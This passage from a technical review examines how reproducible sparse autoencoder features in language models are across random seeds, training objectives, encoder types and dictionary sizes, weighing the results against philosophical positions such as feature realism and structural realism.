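A fair test would use the same networks, layer and texts for both measurements. Researchers could train several networks from different starting weights, then train several SAEs on each network, keeping width, sparsity and training data the same and reconstruction error similar. They would match all features by activity, because directions are comparable only within one network, and compute CKA between the networks.

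The comparison within each network is needed to show how much disagreement comes from the SAEs themselves. Suppose 60 percent of features match between two SAEs on one network, and 55 percent match between SAEs on different networks. Most of the mismatch would then come from the SAEs, and the networks may well have the same features. If the figures were 90 and 15 percent while CKA remained high, structural realists would have a much better case, because the geometry would recur in new networks but most of the features would not.

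Both measurements should also weight features the same way. Feature matching usually counts every feature equally, while CKA gives most weight to the directions that vary most. If two uncorrelated directions have standard deviations of 10 and 1, deleting the second leaves a CKA of 0.99995 with the original. Suvorikova and colleagues studied three language models at two SAE widths each and found that weak features, which together carried only 10 percent of the activity (measured by squared strength), accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the total mismatch between seeds. Even large disagreement about such features could have little effect on CKA.

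## How many features recur when only the random seed changes

The most direct test of whether SAEs find a definite set of features is to retrain one on the same activations with a different seed. Reported match rates range from 30 percent to more than 90 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in SAE size, training length and the definition of a match. But studies with many seeds consistently find that some features recur in nearly every run and others in almost none.

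### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose worked mainly with the language model Pythia-160M. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of its sixth MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Every SAE trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which applies the 0.7 threshold to both encoder and decoder vectors, two of these SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times as large, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 percent.

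In an earlier blog post about this work, the research group EleutherAI justified the threshold of 0.7 by noting that it excludes more than 99 percent of features whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. The post gave a figure of 53 percent for the same model, layer and width, so details of the training or matching can apparently change the result by about ten percentage points.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. Suppose every feature had the same 42 percent chance of a match in each other run, independently of the rest. The share with no match in any of the eight other runs would then be

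$$(1-0.42)^8 \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1 percent. The actual share was about 35 percent, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. Together, the nine dictionaries contained about 100,000 features that occurred in only one of them. The share of such features fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that keeps falling toward zero. Nine runs are few for an extrapolation like this, but they give no sign that a handful of extra seeds would complete the list.

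How often a feature is active partly predicts whether it recurs across seeds. The most frequently active features had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest had none. But many features with no counterpart were active more often than the average feature with counterparts in all eight.

Some unmatched features are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short description of each feature, then tested how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. The average score was 0.72, and guessing would give 0.5. Features that recurred under more seeds scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE also scored well. One of these responded to "the" and other words common in contracts and court documents, and scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in another SAE, which had a cosine of 0.27 with it, responded to punctuation and short connecting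 words and scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose picked such pairs for their contrast, so we can't infer from them how common such cases are, but they do show that a single run can miss features that people would find easy to understand.

### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

With only a few runs, it is hard to tell a feature that recurs half the time from one that recurs almost always. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Again only the starting weights differed. They chose one SAE as the anchor and estimated, for each of its features, the probability of finding a similar one in another run:

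$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\,\cos\big(d_i,\,d_j^{(r)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor, $d_j^{(r)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in run $r$, and $N$ is 95. The term after the summation sign is 1 if any feature in run $r$ has a cosine of at least 0.7 with $d_i$, and 0 otherwise.

About 52 percent of the features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 91 of the 95 other runs. About 10 percent were unstable, recurring in at most 4. The average of $\hat p_i$ over all features was about 0.75, so the remaining 38 percent must have recurred in roughly 60 percent of runs on average.

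The average of $\hat p_i$ is also the average share of the anchor's features that have a match in another run, so 75 percent is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent. The two results are compatible because the studies used different networks, widths and matching rules. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to be similar and to give the same partner as the decoder directions.

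Differences in network and width cannot explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on layer 7 of a version of Pythia-160M, and 57 percent of those features were stable. Since each stable feature recurs in at least 95 percent of runs, two such SAEs must match on at least 54 percent of their features on average. The rest of the gap has to come from other differences, such as the encoder requirement or the choice between MLP outputs and the residual stream. Applying both rules to the same SAEs would separate these causes.

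The share of features that counts as stable also depends on the matching threshold. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the required cosine similarity, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every type of SAE they tried. A percentage of "shared features" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that often fewer than half of features stay the same across seeds, which fits Paulo and Belrose's strict counts but not the looser ones from GPT-2.

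### Width and the number of active features

Paulo and Belrose found that on Pythia-160M, widening the SAE or raising $k$, the number of features active at a time, reduced the overlap between seeds. They concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". The embedding-model SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also matched less often at larger widths.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results are more mixed. The table gives the percentages of stable and unstable features for five of the nine layers they tested.

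| Network and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9 stable, 21.9 unstable | 35.6 stable, 16.1 unstable | 38.7 stable, 8.8 unstable |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4 stable, 3.1 unstable | 47.0 stable, 3.5 unstable | 43.3 stable, 4.0 unstable |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1 stable, 13.6 unstable | 55.8 stable, 10.9 unstable | 63.4 stable, 4.9 unstable |
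| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3 stable, 6.2 unstable | 56.9 stable, 9.6 unstable | 31.6 stable, 46.8 unstable |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1 stable, 0.5 unstable | 62.9 stable, 0.8 unstable | 50.9 stable, 2.0 unstable |

Wider SAEs are usually less reproducible. The share of stable features was lower at the largest width than at the smallest in seven of the nine layers, but it rose in layer 4 of both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, nearly half the features became unstable at the largest width, and no other layer showed a similar jump.

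The effect of $k$ is more consistent. On layer 7 of GPT-2, increasing $k$ from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share from 62 to 50 percent and raised the unstable share from 5 to 12 percent. Reconstruction also improved. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active features leaves an SAE fewer ways to divide up the same activation.

Very small SAEs can agree almost completely across seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with only 15 features to sort the steps in a model's written reasoning into categories. They trained it on activations from a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over each sentence. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3 percent) matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886. They attribute this agreement to the geometry of the activations.

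That explanation is plausible, since 15 directions can capture only the broadest differences between sentences. But the agreement doesn't show that the 15 categories are basic units of the network. In the embedding-model experiments, many features of the smallest SAEs also matched across seeds but were missing from larger dictionaries.

### What the unstable features do

In GPT-2, unstable features mostly respond to the spelling of words. Their descriptions typically mention words that begin with "Tro" or contain "cran". Stable features more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" or words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4 percent of the unstable descriptions and 32 percent of the stable ones. GPT-5 correctly judged whether a feature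 was stable from its description alone in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 50 expected from guessing.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group matters by masking features, which means setting their strengths to zero. For a masked set $M$, they measured the explained variance

$$\mathrm{EV}(M) = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x_{-M}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert_2^2},$$

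where $\hat x_{-M}$ is the reconstruction without the masked features and $\bar x$ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. They also put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 in place of the original activation and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

Unstable features are active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues masked four unstable features for every stable one, choosing both at random and repeating the draw ten times. Masking the unstable features still changed the explained variance only slightly and made the predictions modestly worse. Masking a quarter as many stable features worsened both measures considerably more.

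The test adjusts for how often features are active, but not for how strongly. More of the stable features reach high strengths, and removing a strong feature changes the reconstruction more. The result is also an average over ordinary text, so a feature that is active only when a model is planning to deceive someone would barely affect it, even if the feature mattered a lot in those few cases.

### Does more training remove the disagreement?

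Longer training brings dictionaries from different seeds closer together up to a point, which suggests that stopping too early explains only part of their disagreement. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grew with training time. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features fell early on, then leveled off at about 8 percent. The share of stable features was still rising at the end, but increasingly slowly.

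An SAE's features can keep changing long after its reconstruction stops improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when dictionaries from different seeds were no more similar than random ones. Their similarity kept growing for over 1,000 epochs, until the average feature had a cosine of 0.73 with its nearest neighbor in another run, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries of the same kind.

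Liu also found that SAEs of different widths on Pythia-410M ended up about equally far above the random baseline after enough training. Some of the apparent effect of width may therefore come from ending the training of wide SAEs too soon.

A random baseline also helps in interpreting low scores. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.35 between seeds for SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations, and interprets the runs as "different but equally valid decompositions". Depending on the number of dimensions and features, 0.35 could be close to the score for unrelated dictionaries. If so, the SAEs might have failed to find whatever structure was there, rather than found several valid descriptions of it.

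Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the amount of data directly. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, strict match |
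|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The "same partner" column counts features that the encoder and decoder matchings pair with the same partner, even if the cosine similarity is low. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and very close at 25 million, even though few BatchTopK features met the strict rule at that point.

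This experiment doesn't isolate the seed, because it compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data. The SAEs may even have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, both features have the same position number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. A common starting point could explain much of the agreement on partners. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from one seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching its features between neighboring layers depended on the shared seed.

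Ghosh and colleagues also prove when more data should lead two SAEs to the same features. Both SAEs must have the same training objective, and the average loss on the data must approach its long-run value. Training must also come close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must have the same features apart from their order. More data helps with the second condition but cannot guarantee the last two. The 8 percent plateau in GPT-2 could mean that training keeps getting stuck in worse solutions, as a feature realist would expect, or that several different dictionaries are equally good.

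### A network with random weights

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights to test whether any SAE trained on text would produce some recurring features, whatever the network had learned. The share of stable features fell sharply, and unstable features dominated across a wide range of matching thresholds. The trained network's stable features therefore depend on what it learned, not just on the SAE method and the text.

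Descriptions of features were a much worse guide, because SAEs trained on the random network could still score highly when a language model described their features and predicted where they would be active. A researcher relying only on these scores could mistake features of an untrained network for discoveries about language.

The control does not show what training adds. Training could add individual directions that the network uses as units, or it could arrange the activations so that SAEs tend to divide them in the same way. Either would make features recur in the trained network and not in the random one.

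### Interpreting a stable core and an unstable remainder

Feature realists can treat the stable core as real features and explain the rest as mixtures, training failures or rare features that most runs miss. Runs with different seeds can recover different features even when all of the features exist. In a test with 384 known features, *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) reports that 55 percent were recovered under some of three seeds but not all, while the average quality of recovery was almost identical. But the test used a threshold stricter than 0.9. At 0.8, one of the SAEs had recovered all 384 features halfway through training, so much of the disagreement was about how precisely the features were recovered.

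Rare features alone could explain Paulo and Belrose's results only if there were very many of them. Suppose each SAE used 11,500 of its features, about 35 percent, to represent rare features drawn at random from a pool. If the pool held 100,000, about 62 percent of those drawn would recur in at least one of eight other runs, compared with only about 9 percent if it held a million. Realists who rely on this explanation need a pool closer to a million, just to describe the 768 numbers that one MLP outputs. They can reduce it by treating many of the unmatched features as mixtures, but then those features are not evidence of real units.

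Features that change with the seed are easier for structural realists to explain, especially since Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features tend to lie in subspaces that do recur. Features that recur across seeds are harder to explain for ontic structural realists, who deny that there are individual features. They could say that the geometry in some regions allows only one good sparse description, so every SAE finds the same directions there. A realist about features may reply that a direction fixed so firmly by the activations is all that anyone meant by a real feature.

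On the perspectival reading, the core is relative to a method, and its size does change with $k$, the width and the matching threshold. Pragmatists can use a feature from a single run if it works for their purpose, since a monitor built on it can keep using the same SAE. Barez and colleagues take a similar view, recommending that researchers report stability across seeds and present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

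## How the training method changes the features, and whether any method makes them unique

Much of the seed research used TopK SAEs, so some of the differences between runs might come from TopK and not from the networks. Comparing training methods can test this, but whether one method finds the same features under every seed is a separate question from whether different methods find the same features. A method could find the same features on every run and still find different ones from every other method.

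### Agreement between runs of the same method

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
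| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The standard SAE, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, has almost no unstable features. But with 62 active features it leaves 16.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 percent for TopK with 64. Some of this gap may come from the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

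TopK with 32 active features explains about as much variance as the standard SAE with 91, but only 62 percent of its features are stable, compared with 76 percent for the standard SAE. The standard SAE's stability is therefore not just a side effect of explaining less variance. TopK and BatchTopK give nearly identical results, which suggests that the fixed limit on active features matters more than whether it applies to each token or to a whole batch. JumpReLU reduces the trade-off between stability and variance explained. With 93 active features, it explains as much variance as TopK with 80, and 60 percent of its features are stable, compared with 50 percent for TopK.

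Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M. They tried many training settings for each type of SAE and kept the most consistent ones. They scored each type by the average cosine similarity of matched features, and TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, with about 0.80 for TopK. Their standard SAEs had more features that were hardly ever active, which lowered the average. The two studies also differ in network, score and amount of training, so it is unclear what reverses the order, but no type of SAE was the most stable in both.

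Even perfect repeatability would not show that a method finds the network's real features. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it is run on the same activations, but it always gives directions at right angles to each other, so this repeatability is no reason to think that the network's concepts are at right angles. An L1 penalty likewise pushes every run toward codes with a small total feature activation. If the network's activations aren't organized that way, all the runs can be wrong in the same way.

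### Pooled and regularized dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues tried to make dictionaries more stable by changing the loss so that errors along directions with little variation counted for more. This reduced the share of unstable features but made reconstruction much worse.

They had more success combining the results of several runs. They pooled the features of several trained SAEs, skipping any feature that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool. They then estimated how often each pooled feature recurred, built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

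The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE, and its features were slightly easier to describe in words (0.850 on average, compared with 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests that switch off features to remove specific information. An SAE built from the features that recurred least did worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time.

The unstable features therefore seem largely replaceable. This is welcome for feature realists, since a dictionary made mostly of recurring features loses little. But if the recurring features were already the best solution to the training objective, the brief training should have left them in place, and it moved some of the chosen recurring features toward directions that recur less often. The pool's stability also partly reflects selection, because Gerasimov and colleagues chose its features for their recurrence.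 A harder test would be to build two pools from separate groups of runs, train an SAE from each and compare them.

Jedryszek and Crook, in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized large weights by adding the sum of the squared weights, times a small constant, to the loss of a TopK SAE. Because they kept every decoder direction at length 1, only the encoder weights could shrink. On a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the share of live features that met the strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

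Most features died in the process, meaning their weights shrank to zero. With 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. Dividing by this smaller total is enough to raise the share of matched features almost tenfold. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn mostly the same ones, but they haven't tested this.

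They also tried steering, adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. The success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent, but they steered only with features that had a valid description, and 115 of the 300 features they sampled from the regularized SAE had none. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 8 percent. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage of dead features, and omitting that figure here would make the result look far more impressive than it is.

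### Agreement between training objectives

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an early study of this question, trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three objectives, each combined with an L1 penalty:

- Local training reconstructs the activations of one layer, as in most SAE research.
- End-to-end training replaces the activation with the SAE's output, runs the rest of the network, and minimizes the change in the predicted probabilities for the next token.
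- End-to-end training with downstream reconstruction also penalizes changes to the activations of later layers.

Among three SAEs that harmed GPT-2's predictions about equally, the local SAE used an average of 69 active features per token, the end-to-end SAE 28, and the one with downstream reconstruction 37. Local training therefore seems to use many features to represent details of the activations that have little effect on the output.

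Purely end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the network's behavior, learned quite different features from two seeds, while each of the other objectives gave similar features across seeds. End-to-end SAEs also changed the activations of later layers much more, so they preserved the output partly by sending the computation along a different path. Many sets of features can produce nearly the same output, so behavior alone isn't enough to identify which set the network uses.

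Different training objectives also produced different features. End-to-end features had low average similarity to local ones. SAEs trained with downstream reconstruction had some features that closely matched local features and others that were very different. Braun and colleagues explained one difference in the way perspectivists need, by tracing it to a direction with little effect on the output. The local SAE represented this direction faithfully, while the SAE trained with downstream reconstruction did not.

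### Dictionary size and features with parts

Researchers also choose the dictionary size before training. Leask and colleagues studied its effect by stitching, which means moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. They used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

If adding a feature to the smaller SAE reduces the error, the feature carries information that SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If adding it increases the error, the smaller SAE already represents the same information, and the combined SAE counts it twice. Such a feature can instead replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. This threshold predicted the effect on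 the error fairly well.

For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure", while the closest features in the SAE with 768 had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase for the larger SAE. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one. The smaller SAE is incomplete, but a realist would expect that of any SAE with too few features.

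A second experiment challenges realism more. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

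*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* concludes that large SAEs learn combinations of features rather than atomic ones, partly because the sparsity penalty rewards combinations. But its meta-SAE, a second SAE trained to break the first one's decoder directions into simpler parts, explained only 55 percent of the variance in those directions. For the Einstein feature, the unexplained part may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

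It is also unclear which features are more basic. Leask and colleagues broke down a large SAE's features into ones that resemble a small SAE's. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, rebuilding a small SAE's feature for "transform" from 17 features of a much larger one. Both can work because related concepts often have similar directions, so a few directions from one dictionary can approximate a direction from another. Breaking a feature down into parts is therefore weak evidence that the parts are more basic.

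Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether networks have canonical units at all. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task, as a pragmatist would.

### What each type of encoder assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, explain why changing the type of SAE can change which concepts it finds. Each feature has a receptive field, the set of activations for which it is active. The encoder's design limits the shape of this set, so a feature can be active for exactly one concept only if that concept's activations are arranged in a way that fits those limits.

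In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a feature is active when its score exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With TopK, a feature also has to outscore most other features. If we ignore the offsets, doubling the length of an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so the activation's angle determines which features are active.

A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its activations fall into four groups:

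| Group | Length | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| No concept | 0 | – |
| Concept A | 3 | 0° |
| Concept B | 1 | 30° |
| Concept C | 3 | 60° |

The activation for B is inside the triangle formed by the other three. Any flat boundary with B on one side has at least one of the others on the same side, so no ReLU feature can be active for B alone. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and directions at 0, 30 and 60 degrees can have such a feature. The scores for B are 0.87, 1 and 0.87, so only the middle feature is active, and its strength of 1 reconstructs B exactly. A and C activate their own features in the same way.

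TopK has a different weakness, which is that it always activates the same number of features. Hindupur and colleagues point out that some concepts need more dimensions than others. For example, researchers have found a single direction for whether a statement is true, but the days of the week form a circle in a plane. A fixed $k$ cannot suit both, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number of active features.

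Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions, both in artificial data and in activations from real models. They designed a new type, SpaDE, that allows for curved boundaries and for concepts with different numbers of dimensions. It found concepts that the other types had missed. They conclude that no type of SAE will be best for every network.

This fits the perspectival reading well, but it doesn't rule out realism. Hindupur and colleagues recommend matching the encoder to the true structure of the data, which assumes that one exists. Two types of SAE might also capture the same larger structure with different features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, note that a method can capture a curved set of activations either with a few directions that together span it or with sample points spread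 along it.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

If one type of SAE could be shown to have a unique solution, realists would have a reason to prefer it. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, look for conditions under which an SAE's solution is unique. Their definition of identifiability requires only that separate training runs agree. They set aside whether an SAE finds the network's true concepts, because nobody can check this without already knowing the concepts.

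Let $f$ and $f'$ be the encoders of two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data, and let $D$ and $D'$ be their dictionaries. The SAEs are nearly identifiable if, for almost every activation $x$,

$$\lVert f(x)-\Pi f'(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert D-D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert\le\varepsilon_D.$$

Here $\Pi$ reorders the features and may reverse the signs of some. The first condition requires similar sparse codes and the second requires similar dictionaries. Any two SAEs satisfy both conditions if the error terms $\varepsilon_z$ and $\varepsilon_D$ are large enough, so identifiability in this sense is a matter of degree.

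The condition on codes is not redundant. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while using different features. A simplified version of their construction has four directions in a plane:

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(0,1),\quad d_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1),\quad d_4=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2).$$

The activation (3, 3) equals $3d_1+3d_2$ and also $\sqrt5\,d_3+\sqrt5\,d_4$. Both codes are exact and use two features, so they score equally under the training objective of a TopK SAE with $k=2$. An L1 penalty would be lower for the second code, whose strengths add up to about 4.5 instead of 6. Two SAEs could have this same dictionary, with a cosine of 1 for every matched pair, and still have no active features in common on this input. A monitor on $d_1$ would read 3 in one SAE and 0 in the other.

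The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, not that SAEs learn them. To rule them out, Nelson and colleagues use the restricted isometry property from the theory of sparse signals. It requires that for some small $\delta$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most $k$ active features. In other words, any $k$ features must be close to perpendicular, so that combining them gives a vector of nearly the expected length. This resembles the condition on dictionaries in the atomic theory's uniqueness theorem. Nobody can check it directly for a large dictionary, because 4,096 features have about $10^{96}$ subsets of size 40.

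The approximate version checks only combinations that occur. For two randomly chosen inputs, let $S$ be the set of features that are active on at least one of them. The inequality then has to hold for every code that uses only features in $S$. To measure how far a dictionary is from meeting this condition, Nelson and colleagues compute

$$R(S)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|}-1,$$

where $G_S$ is the table of dot products between the directions in $S$, all of length 1. The formula is simpler than it looks. For each feature in $S$, add up its squared cosines with the other features in $S$, then average these sums. Perpendicular features give 0, and the four directions above give 1.32.

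Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both satisfy the approximate condition and reconstruct almost every activation well. The differences between the SAEs go to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem also assumes that features occur in varied combinations and that their strengths vary enough. While checking the proof in Lean, they found that their original assumption about the strengths was too weak, and replaced it.

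Unlike the atomic theory's theorem, this one doesn't assume that the network has a true dictionary. But its condition of low reconstruction error is hard to meet, and SAEs on real activations are far from the limit in which the differences disappear.

### Results on artificial and real activations

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE:

- AbsTopK keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values, so strengths can be negative. An ordinary SAE often needs two features for a direction and its opposite.
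- A penalty based on $R(S)$ pushes features that are active together toward right angles.
- A multistep encoder revises its code five times, because a single step is often too crude to find the best code even for a known dictionary.

They first tested the three changes on artificial activations built from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. Matched features from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.61 with ordinary TopK and 0.999 with all three changes. The sets of active features also overlapped almost perfectly, and reconstruction error fell from 0.447 to 0.001. TopK was at a disadvantage because feature strengths could be negative in the artificial data but not in TopK. Clustering the known directions made the task harder, and the average cosine with all three changes fell to 0.93.

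On activations from Pythia-160M, the results were quite different:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched features | Overlap of active features | Difference between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

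Overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. With 40 active features in each, TopK's overlap of 0.398 means they share about 23. So the average cosine can be 0.81 even when nearly half of the features active on a typical token differ between the SAEs. AbsTopK raises the number shared to about 31.

The multistep SAE reconstructs best, but its runs agree less than TopK's on feature directions and on which features are active. Its codes differ less in strength, however, so the features on which its runs disagree must be mostly weak. On DINOv2, an image model, the multistep SAE again had the lowest reconstruction error and the least similar dictionaries.

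The penalty did make the features less alike, lowering $R(S)$ on Pythia-160M from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the roughly 0.10 expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. But the overlap of active features fell from 0.631 to 0.526. Codes became more repeatable only when Nelson and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a standard algorithm that picks features from the dictionary one at a time. Even then, they were less repeatable than the AbsTopK encoder's own codes.

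The SAE with the best reconstruction was the most repeatable on the artificial data but the least repeatable on the real activations. The artificial result is what one would expect if there is a single correct dictionary. Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to training that gets stuck in different solutions, and add that their dictionaries may be too small. Critics of feature realism can reply that real activations may have no single best sparse description. These experiments can't distinguish between the explanations, but they show that success on data built from known features doesn't reliably predict what will happen in a real network.

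### Should researchers aim for consistency?

Song and colleagues think researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency, which they argue is attainable. They also argue that it is worth pursuing, because without it researchers have to interpret a new set of features after every training run and can't easily reproduce one another's findings.

Their theoretical argument relies on the spark condition, which requires that no two codes with at most $k$ active features produce the same activation. By a known theorem, if two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both reconstruct a suitable set of examples exactly, they must be the same up to reordering and rescaling. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training favors such dictionaries.

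However, the theorem requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples for $n$ features. That is 940,800 for the smallest artificial dataset that Song and colleagues tried, which had 16 features and $k = 3$. TopK recovered the known directions with an average cosine of 0.97 from just 50,000 examples, so far less data is needed in practice than the theorem requires. For a dictionary with thousands of features, the required number is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing about SAEs on language models.

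In their other simulations, SAEs matched the true features better than they matched each other. When an SAE had 160 features and the data had 80 true ones, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true directions and 0.77 between runs. Each run had found nearly all the true features but used its spare capacity differently. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Low agreement between seeds can therefore understate how well SAEs recover the true features.

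On Pythia-160M, about 83 percent of the matched pairs in their TopK SAEs had a cosine of at least 0.58. A language model rated the descriptions of these pairs 8.3 out of 10 for similarity in meaning, compared with 4.1 for pairs with cosines from 0.34 to 0.58. As in Paulo and Belrose's study, the rarest features were the least consistent, with an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common. The inconsistency of rare features matters for safety if signs of deception are rare in the training text. The score of 0.80 also measures only directions, and Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs had a similar score even though their codes disagreed considerably.

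Nelson and colleagues go further than Song and colleagues by arguing that if interpretability research assumes a true mechanism, and two SAEs reveal different candidates, the candidates "surely cannot both be correct". A pragmatist can reply that neither SAE has to describe the mechanism, because both may be useful ways of dividing the same activations.

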